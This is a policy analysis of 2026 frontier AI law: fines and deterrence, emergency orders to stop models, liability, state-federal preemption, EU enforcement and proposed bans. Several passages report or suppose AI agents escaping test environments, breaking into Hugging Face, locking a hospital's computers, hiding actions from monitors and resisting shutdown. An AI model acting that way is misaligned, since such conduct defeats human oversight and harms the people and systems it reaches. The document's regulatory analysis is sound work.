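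A company can gain far more than a $1 million fine by skipping a test that its framework requires and releasing a model a week early. If the model raises revenue by a fifth, the extra week of sales brings in about $154 million. If half of that is profit, the company gains $77 million, so the fine would not deter it even if the state caught every violation.

The table shows the largest fine for a single violation that lasts 30 days. It includes a Senate bill that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September, which would set fines of up to $250,000 a day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

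| Text | Maximum fine | Total for 30 days | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| Schatz and Warner (bill) | $250,000 a day | $7.5 million | 0.019% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.075% |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day | $60 million | 0.15% |
| EU AI Act (law) | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue | $1.2 billion | 3% |

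Only the European maximum fine exceeds the $77 million gain. It would deter the early release if the chance of paying it were above about 6%. But regulators often fine companies less than the maximum. If the company expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, or $120 million, the chance of paying would have to be above 64%.

The American fines are therefore large enough to make companies file their reports, but too small to affect whether they release a valuable model. Bad publicity and nervous customers give companies further reason to comply. The FRONTIER Act also lets the attorney general ask a court to order compliance, which can stop a company from continuing to benefit from a violation. Still, a drafter could keep the daily fine for late documents and set a much larger one for releasing a model in breach of the developer's own framework.

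### Fixed sums or shares of revenue

A fixed fine is easy to predict, but it falls hardest on small companies. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day applies to every frontier developer. For a start-up earning $20 million a year, 30 days of fines would cost a year and a half of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost $600,000.

In June, Anthropic proposed fines that are based on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. These fines grow with the company, so legislators don't have to keep updating the amounts. But a percentage of revenue would not deter a lab with no sales, so the EU's maximum is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The invented research lab from the coverage example spends $4 billion a year, and €15 million is less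 than half a percent of that. Setting the maximum at 3% of revenue or AI spending, whichever is larger, would raise it to $120 million for this lab.

### Honest mistakes and voluntary reports

Daily fines can discourage a company from admitting a violation. Suppose a developer discovers that its staff have skipped a required check for 100 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could owe $100 million. If it starts doing the check without reporting the violation and has a 20% chance of being caught, its expected fine is $20 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if it cut the fine by more than 80%.

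The FRONTIER Act contains no such discount. Its exception for reasonable, good-faith statements covers transparency reports but not incident reports filed after the 72-hour deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, handles mistakes better. It would require the Homeland Security Secretary to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, and it would not count a trivial violation that the company corrected within 30 days of discovering it. The FRONTIER Act could copy both provisions and not count the days before the company discovered the problem, unless the company had avoided looking for it.

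Prison sentences need more care, since fear of prison could keep good engineers out of safety jobs. The FRONTIER Act allows prison, for up to ten years, only for people who willfully violate an emergency order or cause someone else to. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a much broader bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would allow up to 20 years for some reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A manager who ignores a known risk can be reckless without intending to break the law, and after an accident, prosecutors could easily describe an ordinary misjudgment as recklessness.

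### Three ways to stop a model

| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Anthropic's draft bill (company proposal) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophic harm | An incident that has already happened |
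| Expiry | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final | Not public | None |
| Court's role | Reviews final orders | Decides before the model stops | Reviews the order afterwards |
| Fine for defiance | $10 million a day | Not public | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would still have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and each 90-day renewal requires a new finding.

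The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but could challenge a provisional order only by claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, no court could review it on any other ground. If the model brought in $10 billion a year, those 45 days would cost its developer $1.2 billion in sales, as much as the largest European fine in the table.

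Anthropic's draft avoids this because the judge decides first. Baker Botts adds that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act has broader grounds in one respect. The Homeland Security Secretary could act after an incident that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage, but also after a model resisted a lawful shutdown, hid its actions from monitors or escaped control, even if nobody was hurt. But the Secretary could act only once such an incident had happened outside structured testing, so a test showing that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen would not be enough.

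The fines for defying an order may still be too small. A model with $10 billion in yearly revenue brings in about $27 million a day. If half of that is profit, the developer would make more by defying a FRONTIER Act order and paying $10 million a day than by obeying it. The threat of prison and a court injunction would probably deter the developer more than the fine. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would exceed the profit.

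### Stopping the wrong model, or stopping one too late

Supporters of executive orders worry most about delay. In a press report on his office's website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". A cyberattack can spread in minutes, but a judge who has never seen a model evaluation may need days to understand the evidence.

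Opponents worry that officials will make mistakes or use the power for political ends. A Secretary could suspend the model of a company that had criticized the president, or spare a more dangerous one whose owner was a donor. Anthropic has reason to worry, since in June it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. The dispute helps explain why the company wants a judge to decide, though it doesn't prove that the government would misuse an emergency power.

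How serious each error is depends on how long the stop lasts. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster on a given day, leaving it running for the day has an expected cost of $100 million. Stopping it costs the developer about $27 million in sales, plus whatever its customers lose. A short stop is therefore worthwhile even if there is probably no real danger. But if the daily chance is only one in 10,000, the stop costs more than it saves, and over 45 days the net loss reaches hundreds of millions of dollars.

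This is a reason to let an official act at once but require a judge's approval soon afterwards. If the official's order expired after seven days unless a judge extended it, a mistaken stop would cost the developer in the example about $190 million instead of $1.2 billion. Federal judges can already issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, so Anthropic's design may not be as slow as critics fear. But it would fail if the danger arose before the government's lawyers could file a request.

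None of the three designs would have stopped the Hugging Face attack in July, which was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Detecting and reporting the attack sooner would have helped more than a faster order to stop the model.

### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the government | Stops based on weak evidence | A real danger continues while officials gather proof |
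| Expiry date | A mistaken order that stays in force | A dangerous model returns because officials missed a deadline |
| Chance to cure | Stopping a model that the developer could have fixed | Delay, or a fix that only looks adequate |
| Court review | Mistakes and political favoritism | Delay, if review comes before the order |
| Exclusivity | Officials using another law to avoid the safeguards | No alternative if the authorized official refuses to act |

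The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes all five in some form, but some are weak. At a hearing, the Secretary has to support the order with "adequate evidence," a term the bill doesn't define. Requiring proof that a disaster is more likely than not would be too strict, since a 5% chance of a pandemic is a good reason to stop a model. A better rule would require the Secretary to prove the facts behind the order, such as what the model did in a test, and explain why those facts make the risk too high.

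The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for one. A Secretary who never published methods could skip the assessment. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing them.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and time to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The chance to fix the problem is useful because many dangers come from one feature or one missing protection. Orders can also apply to particular users or features, so the Secretary could cut a model's internet access and leave its translation service running, which would harm customers less than a complete shutdown.

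The exclusivity clause binds the president as well as federal agencies, but it covers only restrictions based at least substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An official might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the security of the government's suppliers. Congress could reduce this problem by letting courts examine whether the stated reason was the real one.

The AI Kill Switch Act has fewer safeguards. Its orders must be proportionate to the incident but have no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Adding an expiry date would have little downside, because the Secretary could issue another order if the danger remained.

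### Liability and a duty of care

A law can make developers pay for the harm they cause, or require them to take reasonable care to prevent it, instead of prescribing safety measures. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If a $2 million filter cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by half a percentage point, it prevents an expected $5 million in damage, so a developer that leaves it out is careless by Hand's test.

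This can save paperwork because the developer chooses its own precautions and may never have to file a report. But courts usually judge those precautions only after someone has been hurt.

In September, Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government would also be able to block some models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. That power would let the government act before any harm, but it would bring back some of the paperwork, since companies would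 have to keep the proof ready.

The negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

Other bills would make it easier to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Lawsuits work well for this kind of harm because the victim is identifiable and the damage is usually small enough for a large developer to pay.

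Liability works less well for a catastrophe. A developer that can pay at most $20 billion has little more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $20 billion one. Cutting the chance of the larger disaster by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion to the public but only $200 million to the developer. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers can't cover unlimited losses either. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm, often using records that the developer holds. Liability is therefore more useful alongside testing and record-keeping duties than in place of them.

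Developers may reasonably ask for protection from lawsuits if they follow the rules. California's SB 813 gives them limited protection by counting an audit under its standards as evidence in court. The FRONTIER Act protects the licensed bodies that assess models, but not the developers. A full shield, or safe harbor, would make costs more predictable, but it would also remove a reason to do more than the law requires. For example, a developer that discovered a danger the rules had missed could skip a $5 million fix and still be immune.

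SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, so a full shield from liability would protect developers with very weak frameworks. A drafter could instead let courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it met a strict government standard, unless the victim showed that the developer had ignored a known danger.

### European enforcement since August

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose fines. So far it has only requested information, the mildest of its powers. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills dates the requests to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies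 received them.

In October the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but a Commission official argued that it would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that experts doubted the Act covered the incidents. If the companies dispute that the Act applies, a court may have to decide before the Commission can collect a fine.

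In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The size of the European fine has therefore not been tested in practice. Even the maximum may have little effect if companies expect a long dispute over whether the law covers their internal tests. On 2 December, a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent took effect, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For the company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $2.8 billion, more than twice the maximum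 for breaking the rules on frontier models. Companies can also tell more easily when they have broken this ban, which makes a large fine easier to justify.

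## Fitting state, federal and European rules together

A developer that sells one model in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union has to follow four sets of rules. Each set is narrow, and much of the work of complying with all four is giving the same facts to several offices.

### One incident and four reports

Suppose the developer from the cost estimate, which earns $600 million a year, has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In March 2028, the developer loses control of one of its AI agents, which locks the computers of a hospital group with sites in Chicago and Dublin. A patient is seriously injured because the surgeons can't open his records.

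The table lists the main filings due that year if none of the rules has changed. The state rules are laws, while the European column follows the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which this developer has signed. A difference is of substance if the developer has to do more work or do it sooner, and of form if it could send the same facts to another address.

| Filing | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Kind of difference |
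|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 5 days, as a serious cyberattack | Substance (deadlines), otherwise mostly form |
| Safety framework | Published | Much the same | Much the same | More detailed, sent to the AI Office | Form among the states, substance for the EU |
| Report on a new model | Published | Much the same | Much the same | More detailed, sent to the AI Office | Form among the states, substance for the EU |
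| Ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes | No | Substance |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | Outside evaluators for some models | Substance |

California also requires the regular summaries of risk from internal use.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the three states define a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in largely the same way. Most of the duplicate work is therefore easy to remove. If an incident report takes 40 hours, as assumed earlier, writing four separately would take 160 hours. Writing one and adapting it three times, at five hours per adaptation, would take 55 hours.

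This developer benefits very little from California's longer deadline, because it has to write an account for New York and Illinois within three days anyway. If California adopts the 48-hour deadline that its agencies proposed in November, the developer will have to meet that one instead. The strictest state in effect sets the deadline for the whole country, even if the other states never change their laws.

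The burden would grow if more states passed similar laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. Those totals cover AI laws of every kind, so they are a poor measure of frontier safety legislation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) names only three state laws on catastrophic risk, those of California, New York and Illinois. If 20 more states copied them, the hospital attack would require 23 state reports instead of three.

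### Shared forms and accepted filings

The mildest remedy is a common form for reporting incidents, because no legislature would have to drop any of its requirements. The first page could give the date, what happened, whether the danger continues and who else might be affected. Each jurisdiction could then add a short annex for anything only it requires.

Agreeing on terms would be harder than designing the page. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the EU Code, the state laws and companies' voluntary commitments don't share thresholds or reporting formats. It also cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The three states have an easier task because their laws already share much of their wording. Illinois might still need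 a new statute to adopt a common form, since its law gives no agency explicit power to make rules.

A jurisdiction could go further and accept a report that a developer has filed somewhere else. SB 53 allows this only for incident reports and only under federal rules. California's emergency office can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to comply with that instead. California would therefore not accept the New York or European report on the hospital attack. Congress has not required developers to report incidents involving frontier models, so the clause has probably not saved anyone a report yet.

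American states could accept a whole framework written for the EU more easily than the EU could accept one written for the states, because a framework detailed enough for the EU would cover most of what the states require. A company that hasn't signed the Code could use its American framework as evidence in Europe, but the AI Office would probably find gaps, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to justify how much risk they accept.

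If a state accepts reports filed with other governments, companies may send everything to the most lenient office. A legislature can prevent this by accepting only reports that are at least as early and as complete as its own law requires. The state should also receive a copy and be able to punish a false statement in the report as if the developer had made it to the state directly.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a good way to share incident reports. Developers would send them to one federal official, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive copies and sue over violations. One report could therefore reach every state. But a federal lawsuit would suspend a state's lawsuit over the same violation, so a federal attorney general who disliked the law could sue first and settle for very little. Letting states object to such a settlement in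 court would reduce that risk.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling displaces stricter ones too. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, either kind of law would replace California's current 15-day deadline. A state's 48-hour deadline would remain in force under a floor but not under a ceiling.

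A ceiling reduces duplicate work the most, because the developer in the example would file one American report. A floor guarantees a minimum everywhere but lets states add requirements. It is also harder to apply, because one law can be stricter in one way and weaker in another. A California law with a 48-hour deadline would require reports sooner than the federal bill. But if it still required them only after an injury, it would not cover some escapes that the federal bill covers.

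Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law is more protective. A drafter could have the federal regulator publish a list of the more protective law for each duty, which developers could rely on until a court changed it. California would then keep its deadline, but the federal definition of an incident would apply.

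### How the federal clause changed during 2026

Congress had already rejected a much broader clause that would have paused most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. Supporters had first asked for a ten-year pause and then offered to accept five years. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

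| Text | State rules that would give way | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June (discussion draft) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July (bill) | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Trahan's outline, November (proposed revision) | Rules weaker than the federal ones | None reported |
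| OpenAI's blueprint, June (company proposal) | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | None stated |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft together. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace more than the three frontier safety laws. According to Roll Call, her office said it would also displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

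Bullock expected courts to go further, because the draft's definition of development included fine-tuning and pre-release testing. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. The ban applied to sales, but in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. Similarly, courts might strike down a state law on how chatbots talk to children if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

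The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, instead lists the subjects on which it would displace state law. The training-data law would probably survive, since it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the act would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 but leave laws protecting minors in place. This is close to what Bullock had called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces only the state duties it replaces with federal ones.

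The clause is still seriously ambiguous. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and "new" could mean either adopted later or going beyond the federal obligations. On the first reading, SB 53 would stay in force alongside the federal law, so developers would file twice. California also couldn't improve SB 53, because a wider list of reportable incidents would be a new obligation. The sponsors clearly intended to displace the existing state laws, and should name those laws in the text.

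Timing is another problem. The bill gives the government 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and gives existing large developers a year to publish their frameworks. If preemption began on the day of enactment, a developer might go six months with no government office to report an escape to. Khan warns of the same gap in OpenAI's plan. Congress could avoid the gap by displacing each state duty only once the matching federal duty had taken effect.

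In July, Trahan praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", in a statement that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Her party then won the House, and on 19 November she published the outline that would turn the clause into a floor. She may now advance the bill without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

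### What each side wants from preemption

State legislators mostly object that they would lose the power to respond to unforeseen dangers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year limit, predicting that technology companies would use it to challenge other state measures in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. One signer, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own AI bill failed, said at the Washington event on 1 December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. The record supports him on speed, since three states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has passed none.

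Industry groups want one set of rules. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said at the same event that small businesses might withdraw from some states because of inconsistent requirements. His example was laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but they don't concern frontier models, and the three frontier safety laws put their heavy duties only on companies earning more than $500 million a year. Those three laws duplicate each other more often than they conflict, and a common form would remove much of the duplication.

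CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The total depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, so it isn't evidence that displacing SB 53 alone would save nearly as much.

Safety groups disagree about how much preemption to accept. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

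Bullock would accept narrow preemption in return for a strong federal law, because a federal agency could do things that states can't. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a very general framework. A federal regulator with the power to set minimum quality standards could demand more.

He also warns that officials will act without a law if Congress doesn't write one. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The company had no hearing first, which a statute would have given it. The lack of a hearing is a better argument for federal legislation than the burden of filing three reports.

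### OpenAI's bargain and Anthropic's

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft. It proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states develop the rules first and Congress then adopts them. The federal rules would build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The government would add compulsory tests of the most capable models before release, and Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks. States could still legislate on youth protection, electricity and AI education.

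Anthropic would divide the subjects similarly, leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states. The companies differ more on how the federal law would protect the public. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal evaluator could recommend safeguards for a model but not block it. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it could release the model without penalty if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a dangerous release.

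Anthropic's plan would therefore give a state more protection in return for giving up its own law. Under OpenAI's plan, the protection would be weakest when the evaluator was overloaded. Khan suggests extending a missed deadline for a limited time instead of letting the release go ahead. OpenAI's plan would be easier to pass because it gives no official the power to stop a product.

OpenAI's phrase "the same frontier safety risks" needs a definition too. Khan expects years of lawsuits over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. The FRONTIER Act's list of duties is a safer model for drafters, because a judge can more easily tell whether a law requires incident reports than decide which risk it addresses.

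### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Their Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, if everyone voted. A bill with only Democratic support could therefore pass the House but would be unlikely to become law.

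LegiScan showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The new members will include Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who wants independently verified federal safety standards with fines for violations, according to Crowell & Moring.

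AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees. Members of both parties formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and it already has more than two dozen members, which is a more hopeful sign for a bipartisan bill.

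Voters have given Congress a reason to act but little guidance on how. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of those voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about catastrophic risks such as pandemics.

Until Congress acts, the closest thing to a national rule is the accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for skipping an audit. It doesn't cover other developers or replace any state or European filing. But a developer that falsely claimed to have kept one of the promises could violate SB 53.

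### Proposals for a ban or a pause

Some members of Congress think narrow rules are the wrong approach. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Sanders told the Senate in December that it is "insane" to keep expanding a technology that many experts say people can't control.

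Other proposals are similar. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress puts a list of safeguards in place. Irreplaceable, a new advocacy group, wants to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. In a September poll by AP and NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though that doesn't mean they would support a ban.

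Critics of surgical regulation doubt that safeguards can work. A law like SB 53 is based on the assumption that a developer can test a dangerous model, reduce the risk and release it. If nobody can reliably control the next generation of models, more reports on them will not prevent a catastrophe, and only stopping their development would. But a pause would delay useful models, and an American law would not stop developers abroad. Trump, who could veto such a law, regards AI as critical to global competition.

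A ban also needs precise definitions, perhaps more than a reporting law does, because a developer covered by mistake would lose its product rather than just file extra paperwork. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders–Casar criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could already apply to models on sale, since a released OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could dispute each one.

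The ban on recursive self-improvement in Khanna's planned bill has the same difficulty. Khan says there is no agreed way to measure such improvement. To enforce the ban, officials would need tests that don't exist yet and access to developers' internal work to run them.
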